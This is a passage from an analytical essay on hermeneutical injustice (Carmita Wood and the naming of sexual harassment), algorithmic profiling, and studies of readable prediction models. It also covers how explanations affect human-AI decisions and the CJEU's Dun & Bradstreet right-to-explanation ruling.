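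Enoch's argument requires an adviser with a known record. Lange, in *Calibrated Epistemic Deference to Conversational AI in Mental Healthcare*, argues that patients can rationally give a chatbot's output weight in proportion to its demonstrated reliability, even where trusting it would be inappropriate. The participants who had read about the potted plants did not adjust in this way. Lange's claim is about what people should do, so this result doesn't refute it, but it suggests that people would need help doing it. Errors may also be harder to notice when many people consult the same system. If Eleanor's friend is wrong about meat, another friend may correct the mistake, but this is less likely if both friends have asked the same chatbot.

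A chatbot does have one advantage, which is that Eleanor can ask it why eating meat is wrong, what follows for venison and eggs, and what the best opposing argument is, without trying anyone's patience. If she then works out for herself what to say to her neighbour, Hills should not object to where she got the help. Sharma and colleagues' classifiers picked out users who wanted a verdict, so the flagged conversations don't show how many people use Claude this way.

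## Carmita Wood and the missing name for harassment

Eleanor cannot explain why eating meat is wrong, but she can easily say what her question is about. Carmita Wood, who worked at Cornell University until 1974, had trouble saying why she had left her job when an official asked. The philosopher Miranda Fricker made Wood her central example of hermeneutical injustice, a wrong that concerns the ideas people have for interpreting their own lives. Fricker took the story from Susan Brownmiller's memoir of the women's movement, *In Our Time*.

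Clanchy (2023), in *Transparency Politics and Its Limits*, retells Wood's story with details from a later history. Wood joined a nuclear physics laboratory at Cornell in 1966. Five years later she became its first female administrative assistant, which brought her into regular contact with a distinguished professor. He would brush against her breasts while reaching for papers, or stand where she could see him and jiggle his hand suggestively in his pocket. By 1974 the stress had given her chronic arm pain that several doctors could not relieve. She applied for a transfer to another department, and when that failed she resigned.

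Wood had children to support, so she applied for unemployment benefit. In New York, people who had resigned could get it only if the Department of Labor accepted that they had a good reason. Brownmiller writes that when an official asked for her reason, Wood was ashamed and "at a loss to describe the hateful episodes". She said her reasons were personal, and the department refused the claim.

Wood then went for help to Lin Farley, a former journalist who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Baker (2005), in *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement*, reports that when Farley taught the course the previous autumn, she could find little to read on the subject, so she and her students talked about their own jobs. Each of them had quit or lost a job at least once because of how men behaved. Karen Sauvigné, who worked with Farley, recalled that Wood's story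 was like theirs and that none of them had ever told anyone. They decided to hold a speak-out, a meeting at which women testify about their own experience. They needed a name for the behaviour to use in the publicity, and somebody suggested "sexual harassment".

*Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation* (Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné, 1975), a press release dated 3 April, contains one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase "sexual harassment". It announced a new organisation, Working Women United. On 4 May, about 275 women attended the organisation's speak-out in Ithaca, where Cornell is. About 20 of them spoke, according to *Speak Out Draws Tears and Anger* (Friedman, 1975). In August, the *New York Times* brought the phrase to a national audience with a long article by Enid Nemy, *Women Begin to Speak Out Against Sexual Harassment at Work*.

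Wood still did not get her benefit. Clanchy reports that she lost her appeal, apparently before she went to Farley, although Farley and colleagues described an appeal as still under way in April 1975. In *Woman Alone*, Wood (1975) wrote that her young son had to defend her at school, and that one group of interviewers told her they could not afford to hire anybody involved in such a controversy. By August she had found another job at Cornell.

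### A gap in shared concepts

On Fricker's account, a person suffers hermeneutical injustice when she tries and fails to make an important social experience intelligible, to herself or to others, and hermeneutical marginalisation is a significant cause of the failure. A group is hermeneutically marginalised if its members have less than a fair part in producing and spreading the ideas people use to interpret social life. In the early 1970s, men held most of the positions in courts, newspapers, universities and personnel offices from which someone could bring a new term into common use. It is unsurprising, then, that the common vocabulary lacked a name for an experience that many women and few men had.

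Wood could have said that the professor made her feel uncomfortable, but that word also covers minor annoyances, such as a colleague's humming, that wouldn't entitle someone who quit to unemployment benefit. Fricker argues that the concepts available to Wood fitted her experience badly, and that this was unfair as well as unfortunate. A patient whose disease no doctor has yet described may be equally unable to explain what is wrong with her, but she is only unlucky unless her group's exclusion from medicine helps to explain the doctors' ignorance.

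Fricker uses "intelligible" to include being intelligible to other people, which is broader than the sense that matters for Wood's own agency. But the official also had to decide on Wood's claim, and to decide as she needed him to, he had to find the professor's behaviour intelligible as a reason for leaving a job.

### What the name made possible

The new name could help a woman understand what was happening to her, help other people understand her, and help women act together. It did these things to very different degrees.

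The best evidence about self-understanding comes from the transcript of Working Women United's *Speak-Out on Sexual Harassment of Women at Work* (1975). After Kate Harps, a secretary, stopped going out with her boss, he began to criticise her typing and her clothes. She had believed the trouble was her own inability to cope with him. After hearing other women, she was beginning to feel that "it's not me", and that the men and "the way it's set up" were at fault. Wood's daughter, Angela Faust, had built up a music booking business with a man who refused to make her a partner on paper. She said she had recognised her situation only while listening to women at a planning meeting. Louisa, an eighteen-year-old, had left a job at a delicatessen where drunken students jeered at her. At the time, she had thought only that the job made her "uptight".

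These women changed their normative judgements as well as their vocabulary. Harps had thought that she was managing a difficult man badly, and she came to think that somebody had wronged her. This also affected what she might sensibly do. Someone who thinks she is at fault will try to handle her boss better or get away from him, and Harps had done both. But hearing other people's stories seems to have contributed at least as much to the change as the name did. The organisers had also worked closely with the main speakers for weeks, so some of the testimony may reflect the organisers' views.

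The name did less to make other people understand, even when they learned it quickly. Denise Rush, a union committeewoman at a factory, told the meeting that on the day the leaflets arrived, the men shouted "That's sexual harassment" whenever anybody did anything, and laughed hysterically. One of them slammed a leaflet down on her desk.

The name probably had its greatest effect on what women could do together. There were no figures on the problem, and it is hard to survey people about something that has no agreed name. At the speak-out, Working Women United handed out numbered questionnaires, offered free help from two lawyers, and told women that federal law against employment discrimination might cover their cases. In 1976, activists in Massachusetts founded the Alliance Against Sexual Coercion and surveyed more than 200 rape crisis centres and working women's groups. Baker reports that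 every group that replied had received calls about work-related sexual assault, but none had a programme for dealing with them.

The meaning of the name was still unsettled. Susan Madar applied it to employers passing her over because they did not find her attractive, and another speaker applied it to her fear that being known as a lesbian would end her career. Women in mines and on building sites later pressed for a definition that covered hostile treatment by coworkers as well as a supervisor's demands for sex. The group in Ithaca had supplied the phrase and some clear examples, and other women worked out much of the concept afterwards.

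### Whether the women lacked a concept

Several philosophers doubt that Wood failed to understand what had happened to her. Clanchy cites Rebecca Mason and others, who observe that Wood took her problem to a feminist who ran discussions about women's experiences, which suggests she had some idea what sort of problem it was. More broadly, Mason objects that Fricker treats the concepts of powerful people as though they were everybody's. The people who have an experience may have a concept for it even if officials and judges do not, and may have discussed it among themselves for years in terms that nobody in authority uses.

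In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Gaile Pohlhaus names the corresponding fault in listeners "willful hermeneutical ignorance". People in dominant positions show it when they refuse to take up ideas developed by people in less powerful positions. She develops the idea from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury convicts a Black man, Tom Robinson, of a rape he did not commit. On this view, listeners sometimes fail to understand because understanding would oblige them to change something.

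The documents from 1975 give the objection a good deal of support. In Brownmiller's account, "personal" was Wood's word. Farley and colleagues attribute it to the state unemployment service, which they say had ruled her reasons "personal" and "non-compelling". They add that the ruling took in both the harassment and the physical effects of her long anxiety. If so, the service had by then heard much more than one vague word, and it still said no. (They were campaigning for Wood, and they describe the ruling in a phrase that the officials are unlikely to have used, so their summary needs some caution.)

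In the same press release, Wood said that pinching, rubbing, leering and immoral proposals were "as intolerable as poor lighting, safety hazards or insufficient ventilation". This explains well, without using the new name, why the professor's behaviour was a reason for leaving a job. But she said it after talking with Farley's group, so we cannot infer from it what she could have said in the claims office. A month later, at a meeting called to discuss sexual harassment, she told the audience that she could not talk about her own case because it was "too heavy", even though she now had the concept and 275 sympathetic listeners. Perhaps shame and distress had also silenced her in the claims office.

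A mailroom worker who gave only her first name, Lou, had less trouble being understood. She told a man in her company's personnel department, in confidence, that her boss put his hands on her and had snapped her bra. He replied that what she was saying was very serious. The next week he warned her that she would be sued for slander or libel if she told anyone, and gave her four months to find another post in the company or resign. He seems to have understood her perfectly and threatened her for that reason. Clanchy argues that people can also have an interest in remaining unintelligible to others, and Lou may well have wished she had kept quiet.

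Some women took legal action before the term "sexual harassment" existed. In August 1974, Paulette Barnes, who worked for a federal agency in Washington, lost a case over her boss's advances. Three of the six women behind the leading early lawsuits were African American, and Baker thinks that their knowledge of race discrimination helped them see sexual demands at work as discrimination too. They applied an existing legal concept to a problem that had no name. Five of the six trial courts ruled against the women, three of them after the *New York Times* had printed the new term, and judges called the problem personal and isolated. Appeal courts began to reverse these decisions in 1977, and the Supreme Court held in 1986 that sexual harassment was unlawful discrimination. Baker credits publicity with part of the change, but this can't have been the publicity from the large speak-out that activists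 held in New York in October 1977, because Barnes had won her appeal that July.

Fricker has a partial reply, because her definition covers a failure to make oneself intelligible to others. Wood may therefore have suffered hermeneutical injustice in the claims office even if she understood her situation completely. For this reason, Clanchy considers only what happened in the claims office. Some women at the speak-out had also lacked the concepts they needed. When Mary Moon was a motel chambermaid at fifteen, male guests offered her ten dollars to stay in their rooms. She had never heard the word "intercourse" and did not really know what they were asking. The objection succeeds against the claim that all the women lacked the concepts they needed, and probably against the claim that Wood did.

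### From understanding to action

Wood acted intentionally before anybody had named her problem. She asked for a transfer and then resigned, and she could have said why, at least to herself. So she could act without the concept of sexual harassment, though she did need to comprehend that the professor would probably keep touching her if she stayed.

Lou's case counts against the claim that comprehension is sufficient for action, if the action is making the behaviour stop. She knew what her boss was doing, objected to it repeatedly, once drew a circle around herself and told him not to touch anything inside it, and finally reported him. She lacked the power to make him stop because he and the personnel department controlled her job. A better concept would not have given her that power, although it might have helped her if a judge had understood it.

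The women's new understanding widened what they could reasonably intend. "I thought I was alone, you know, until I started this," Wood told the speak-out. A woman who thinks she has met one unpleasant man may look for another job. If she discovers that the women around her have all met him or someone like him, it begins to make sense to count cases, look for lawyers and try to change the law. Part of what Wood learned was a fact about other women, which she could have learned without a new term, but the term made that fact much easier to pass on.

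Clanchy also points out that Wood needed to be intelligible to the official only because her income depended on it. A generous basic income, paid to everyone without conditions, would have supported her without requiring her to explain anything. It would not have stopped the professor, but it would have increased her power to act by making it easier to afford to leave him, even if nobody understood any more than before.

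### Profiling and isolation

If women understood harassment better by comparing their experiences, anything that prevents comparison might keep a harm from getting a name. *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* (2025), by Silvia Milano and Carina Prunkl, argues that computer systems which profile people can do this. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Profiling systems use data about people to decide what each of them will see, such as which advertisements.
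2. Each person sees her own results and not other people's, a condition that Milano and Prunkl call epistemic fragmentation.
3. People whom a system treats in the same way therefore find it hard to share and compare their experiences.
4. People need to share and compare experiences in order to develop new concepts for harms, take them up and apply them.
5. So people whom profiling harms are likely to lack what they need to identify the harm and say what is wrong with it. (From 3 and 4.)
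6. They then suffer a hermeneutical injustice.

The history of Working Women United supports step 4 fairly well. Step 3 seems the weakest, because people who are isolated on a website need not be isolated elsewhere. The women in Ithaca had worked in different places for different men, and they compared their experiences in a classroom. People who suspect a system of treating them badly can do the same, or post screenshots. Milano and Prunkl claim only that fragmentation makes it harder to form and use new concepts. That claim is easier to defend, but the argument then depends on how much harder it is, which needs to be tested by experiment.

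Fragmentation probably does the most damage when people do not know that anything has happened to them. Wood had plenty of episodes to describe once she found someone to tell. If a system shows advertisements for well-paid jobs mainly to men, a woman who never sees them has no episode to describe, and nothing on her screen looks wrong. If she already understands what sex discrimination is, she lacks evidence rather than a concept, and it is less clear that Fricker's term applies. Even with a legal right to an explanation, she would learn only about her own case. She and her friends could find out more by asking some men to open the same page and write down what they saw, but she or a friend would first have to suspect that men were seeing different advertisements.

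## Readable prediction models and the people who use them

Women who compare the advertisements on their screens can learn what a profiling system does, but not how. Some prediction models are simple enough to read in full, and computer scientists have hoped that people who can read a model will use it better. Two older studies seem to disagree about this. In 2015, researchers showed how reading a model that predicts pneumonia deaths could expose an error that would have endangered patients. In 2018, other researchers found that people who could read a model that predicts apartment prices were worse at correcting one of its biggest mistakes.

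### Asthma and the pneumonia model

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, whose calculations nobody could follow. A less accurate method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia.

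The rule matched the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of dying below that of other patients. Without hospital care, their risk is much higher. The models had information about each patient's condition but not the treatment that followed, so asthma itself looked protective. A hospital that used such a model to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care they needed.

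The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining the networks without the asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else might be wrong. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive treatment, for instance, a network's predictions might favor sending them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead, an older method that gives each fact about a patient a single weight. It also counted asthma as protective, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

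Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to some of the same data with a method that is almost as easy to read, the generalized additive model. It has the form

risk = g⁻¹(b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …)

Each x is a fact about the patient, such as her age or temperature, and each f is a curve that converts the fact into points. The model adds the points to a baseline b, and g⁻¹ converts the total s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The baseline is about −2.2, so a patient for whom every curve gives zero has a risk of about 10%. Being under 50 subtracts about 0.27 points, which lowers that risk to about 8%. Being 86 adds 0.35 points, which raises it to about 14%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point alone raises a 10% risk to about 23%.

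Because the model only adds up the contributions of its terms, a reader can look at one curve at a time. Logistic regression also adds, but all its curves are straight lines. In the additive model, the risk from age can stay flat until 50 and then climb. The most accurate version also had ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, which readers can view as heat maps. With one curve for each of the 46 facts about a patient, that made 56 graphs.

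The data covered 14,199 patients, of whom about 11% died. Caruana and colleagues trained the models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Readable? | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
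| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | No | 0.849 |

The differences are small, but making the model readable did not noticeably reduce its accuracy here. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on these data, which would put them roughly level with the best additive model. Zhou and Danks discuss the argument that the best readable model can never beat the best model of any kind. That is still true, but in this case any gap was too small to justify choosing an opaque model.

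Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its graph so that asthma adds points. Each term's graph averages zero across the patients in the training data, so deleting a term does not push the predictions up or down overall. Caruana and colleagues also noticed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to be protective, which researchers on the original project had missed. They suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, so they investigated and found no recorded rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled the data had entered every normal rate as zero.

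These discoveries are better evidence for readable models than the asthma case, because Caruana and colleagues already knew about the asthma problem and only had to check that it appeared in the model. But they did not confirm their suspicion about lung disease and chest pain, or test whether doctors who had never heard the asthma story would spot the problem among 56 graphs. A reader needs some medical knowledge to spot it, because the asthma graph looks as trustworthy as the cancer graph, which correctly shows a higher risk. Redrawing the graph takes even more knowledge, because the reader can't tell from the data how many points asthma should add.

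Deleting a term may also not fully repair a model. Caruana and colleagues warn that their curves show correlations, not causes, and that adding or removing facts and retraining the model would change the curves. If a hospital dropped asthma from its records and retrained the model, a related fact such as wheezing might take over part of asthma's effect. Caruana (2017) nevertheless concluded in a later talk that a human expert must be able to understand and edit a model before anyone uses it on patients, however accurate it is on test data.

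### Pricing apartments

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what readability does for ordinary users. In four preregistered experiments, they asked 3,800 people, whom they recruited on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, to estimate what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and everyone who had a model saw the same predictions from it. Only the presentation of the model varied. Some people had a model that used two of the facts, and others had one that used all eight. Some saw the formula, and for the rest the model was a black box. The clear model with two features was

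price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, in four groups with a model and one without. They practised on ten apartments, learning the true price each time, and then estimated the prices of twelve more without learning the true ones. For each of the twelve, people with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

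The last two apartments were traps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented one of them, so it has no true price. It had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives a price of $1,516,000, including $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model predicted $1,190,000.

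People with the clear two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, as the researchers had expected, but people with the clear eight-feature model did worse than even those who saw no formula. On ordinary apartments, people followed the clear two-feature model no more closely than the opaque eight-feature one. They would have done better on average by copying the model than by adjusting its predictions. Still, people with any of the models made smaller errors than people with none.

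On the trap apartments, having a model made people's estimates too high. A clear model made this worse for the three-bathroom apartment, where people who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who could not. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the prediction, although people with a clear model ended up further from the true price. Later experiments changed the conditions to find out why.

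| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did people with a clear model correct the three-bathroom apartment less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, close to the national level | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before hearing of a model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants saw a warning about unusual layouts | Yes without the warning, no significant difference with it |

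### Why predicting the model did not help people correct it

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations for why people corrected the black-box model better than the clear one. One is that a screen full of coefficients distracts people, so they fail to notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms. The other is anchoring, the tendency of a number seen earlier to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict, and that guess was still on the screen when they gave their own estimate. People with the clear two-feature model correctly guessed a high number. People with a black box apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, and anchoring on that wrong guess improved their own estimates. Their poorer understanding of the model may therefore be part of the reason they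 corrected it better.

The third experiment fits both explanations. People priced all twelve apartments before they heard of a model, so they had already looked at each layout, and the price they later saw beside the prediction was their own. In the fourth experiment, nobody had to guess what the model would predict, but people with a clear model still did worse, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They moved further from the prediction, and the disadvantage of the clear model largely disappeared.

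This is good evidence that people had overlooked the bathrooms. It is weaker evidence that the formula had overloaded them, because the message also included an instruction to take the layout into account, so they knew what to do as well as what to notice. Some of the disadvantage may also have remained. For an even stranger apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, people with the clear model still seemed to correct its prediction somewhat less, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

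Another, more general reason to expect this result is that predicting the model's output takes only knowledge of the formula, while correcting it also takes knowledge of apartments and some occasion to compare the two. The formula leaves out bedrooms, and a reader has to notice that they are missing. She can multiply three bathrooms by $350,000 without wondering whether anybody would pay that much for the third one in a one-bedroom apartment. Her understanding of the formula enables her to predict the model's output in new cases, but that is not enough to correct it.

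The researchers used the same formula to design their traps. They saw that it gave bathrooms a very large weight and worked out which apartments it would overprice. They add that this would have been harder with a black box. But they knew statistics, had plenty of time and were looking for the model's weak points, whereas the participants were trying to get through a series of prices.

### What people expect to do with an explanation

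The participants could act on what they learned about the model only by entering a different price. Doctors and teachers who use AI systems have many more options. Researchers call an explanation actionable to the degree that it helps its recipient act, but they have disagreed about what counts. Some look at whether a programmer can fix a fault, and others at whether a patient changes her habits.

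In *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026) asked nine doctors and five computer science teachers what they would do when using an AI system to help make a decision. The doctors imagined choosing a drug dose for a hospital patient who was also seeing other doctors, and the teachers imagined placing students in courses. Each participant looked at a picture of a screen, with buttons that didn't work, and talked through the decision. The sessions averaged over an hour.

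Mansi and colleagues drew up 12 categories of information from the transcripts and linked them to 60 actions. People take 13 of these actions with the system, such as asking it for more information, and 17 outside it, such as consulting a colleague. The other 30 are changes in a person's mind, such as recognising another option.

Only a few of the categories concern how the model works. Participants wanted to know which facts had affected the recommendation and how different facts would have changed it, and counterfactual explanations supply this information. They also wanted to know who had built the system, what other users had done with its advice, and how soon somebody would answer a question. One doctor thought 20 minutes was about right for a medical question. A teacher who saw that a system was 95% accurate asked what would happen to the other 5%.

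They most often mentioned references to sources they already trusted, such as practice guidelines or state teaching standards. This suggests that they expected to check the recommendation against their profession's knowledge, as well as follow how the system had reached it. The pneumonia model needs this kind of check, because nobody can tell from its graphs alone that the asthma graph is wrong.

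Changes of mind were the most frequent type of action, with about 2,190 instances, compared with 200 interactions with the system and 270 actions outside it. Some of these changes of mind are probably not actions. One doctor said they would trust the application more, and added, "I know that's not an active verb." If we ask the doctor why, we are asking for evidence that the system deserves trust, which is not Anscombe's question about a person's reason for doing something. A doctor who thinks up alternative treatments, or compares the recommendation with a guideline, is doing something on purpose, but getting frustrated, which Mansi and colleagues also include, is something that happens to her. Trust and frustration affect what people do next, so a designer should care about them, but an explanation that produces only trust hasn't yet enabled anyone to act.

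A bigger limitation is that the participants described what they would do in an imagined situation. No doctor prescribed anything, and the picture of the screen, which included a button for requesting an audit, probably suggested some of the actions. The first apartment experiment gives a reason for caution, because people said they were more confident in the clear two-feature model than in the opaque eight-feature one but followed it no more closely. Mansi and colleagues call their work formative and sensibly suggest that designers use it to write down which action they expect each piece of information to support, and then watch whether users take that action.

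### Whether explanations improve decisions

Few experiments measure how explanations affect the quality of people's decisions rather than their trust. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) did this with 320 online participants. Each made 20 judgements about either whether a person earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw predictions from the language model GPT-4o, which were right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. One group saw only the prediction, and three groups also read a model-written explanation supporting it, in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

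The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy, although people who read neutral ones followed the predictions more often than people who read none. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that this increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, which would explain why agreeing more often with a fairly accurate system did not help. GPT-4o can write equally fluent explanations for wrong and right predictions, so an explanation may give the reader very little sign of whether the prediction is right.

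Marusich and colleagues also produced explanations with models newer than GPT-4o. After comparing the texts, they do not expect very different results, but they have not tested the new explanations on people. They also cite a 2025 study by Martens and colleagues, in which stories written by a language model greatly improved people's understanding of how an AI system reasoned but did not affect whether people agreed with it. Explanations sometimes improve decisions, and Marusich and colleagues cite an experiment on picking mushrooms at an art festival as a sign that the results may depend on the task.

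Another possibility is that people need practice. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-analysed 74 studies of people making decisions with help from an AI system. An earlier analysis of these studies had found that people with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Only 10 of the 74 studies had any conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. A typical study gave people 30 cases in one session, with no practice or feedback.

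Berger and colleagues measured, in standard deviations, how much better a person and a system did together than the better of the two did alone. When people had explanations but no feedback, the combination did worse by 0.31 (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). When they had both, it did better by 0.30, but the interval was −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect might be zero or negative. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make little difference. The researchers infer that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the system is.

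The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from 24 measurements with both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback to some participants but not others. The studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, although the pattern held when Berger and colleagues accounted for a dozen other characteristics one at a time.

The experiment with GPT-4o also counts against it, because participants learned after every judgement whether they had been right, and the explanations still didn't help. Twenty judgements may be too few, or feedback may be useful only when the explanations of wrong predictions differ noticeably from those of right ones. Similarly, Berger and colleagues say that in the three studies for which they had data on individual judgements, people learned to side with a better-performing AI only if informative signals were available.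 The people pricing apartments had feedback on ten practice apartments, but none of these had two bathrooms and one bedroom, so they couldn't learn that the model would fail on such apartments.

### Experts with an eraser

The pneumonia and apartment studies differ most obviously in who read the model. Caruana and colleagues could consult medical experts, and they examined the graphs for errors before anybody used the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited members of the public and, in the first experiment, paid them $2.50 each to judge 22 apartments.

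Greater knowledge probably explains only part of the experts' success. It was necessary in the pneumonia case, because someone who doesn't know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous will see nothing wrong with the graph. But the people pricing apartments probably knew enough to see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom, and they seem not to have used that knowledge until prompted. Their results hardly changed when the prices became more familiar, but improved as soon as somebody drew their attention to the layout.

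The experts could also change the model, and deleting the asthma term would correct it for every later patient. A participant who realised that the formula overvalued bathrooms could not lower the $350,000, so she had to remember the problem and adjust her own estimate each time. In Zhou and Danks's terms, the clear formula gave participants information suited to an engineer when they were doing a user's job. The red warning came much closer to what they needed.

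The studies cannot show which of these differences matters most, because the studies differ in all of them at once. Caruana and colleagues also had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many errors their experts missed, or whether experts with a black box and enough test cases would have found the asthma problem too. Researchers could learn more by giving the apartment formula to estate agents as well as to the public, and letting half of each group change the weight on bathrooms before they start pricing.

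## An automated credit refusal and what its subject could do

Unlike the people who priced apartments with a model's help, a customer in Austria, whom the courts call CK, could not ignore a computer's assessment. A mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with her because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit as too poor. CK wanted to know why, and the Court of Justice of the EU eventually ruled on what the company had to tell her in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

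### How the case reached the court

CK first went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to disclose more than it already had. It had told CK her score and that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the company had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, by not telling her more.

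The phrase "equal weighting" explains very little. Even if CK knew which facts the company meant, she could not tell whether her address had raised or lowered her score, by how much, or what score she needed.

The judgment was final, but Dun & Bradstreet gave CK nothing more. When she asked the City Council of Vienna to enforce it, the council decided that the company had already done enough. She then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to work out what the company would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to disclose at least the data it had used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

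The assessment behind the refusal was worth checking because it treated CK as unable to pay €10 a month, although the information Dun & Bradstreet had given her showed that she had very good credit. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the company's account was untrue, and in February 2022 it asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

### What the company had to explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may decide this way when it needs to for a contract, when a law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let her ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and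 Article 12 requires the company to provide it in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form".

The operator refused the contract and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score, so each might have said that the other should explain the decision. The Court of Justice had largely ruled out this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to deal with someone.

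Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. The word "explanation" appears in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's introduction and is not binding by itself. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that the regulation entitled people to general information about how a system worked, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. The judges in CK's case held instead that Article 15 gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced.

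The judges reasoned that CK has a right to contest the decision and cannot do so effectively unless she understands the reasons for it, so the information must be good enough for that purpose. They also compared translations of "meaningful". The Dutch version uses a word for useful and the Romanian one a word for relevant, while the English and German words can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. This comes close to the idea that things are intelligible to someone for some purpose, except that here the law sets the purpose.

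Dun & Bradstreet therefore had to describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" in a way that let CK understand which of her data it had used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should understand how it had used them. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company could not use the calculation's complexity as an excuse.

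The Vienna expert had put the formula on the list of things CK must receive, and both views are reasonable. A formula is exact, so someone with the right training can use it to check whether the score follows from the data. A plain summary is easier to use, but it can be wrong without the reader noticing, and CK seems to have received a wrong one. The Court of Justice addressed this mainly by allowing CK to ask for the data and the credit profile. If the real profiling produced a different result from the one she was told about, the company also has to explain the difference.

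The judges also suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. They did not say that companies must explain decisions this way, or that such an explanation will always be enough.

Under the ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

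This arrangement protects CK from a false explanation better than her own reading could. But a judge might see the formula and confirm that the company applied it correctly, while CK gets only a summary and is told that a judge has checked it. The score would then be more intelligible to the judge than to her.

### The AI Act and the GDPR proposals

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* creates a second right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person asking, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain clearly what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were.

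Article 86 is wider than the GDPR in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a system. Suppose a clerk reads a credit score, considers the customer's other circumstances and turns her down. The GDPR's right might not apply, because the computer did not decide alone, but Article 86 could. However, Article 86 does not apply where EU law already gives people the same right, so CK would still have relied mainly on the GDPR.

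It is less clear when people can use the new right. Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the main duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Article 86, but the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk start only on 2 December 2027.

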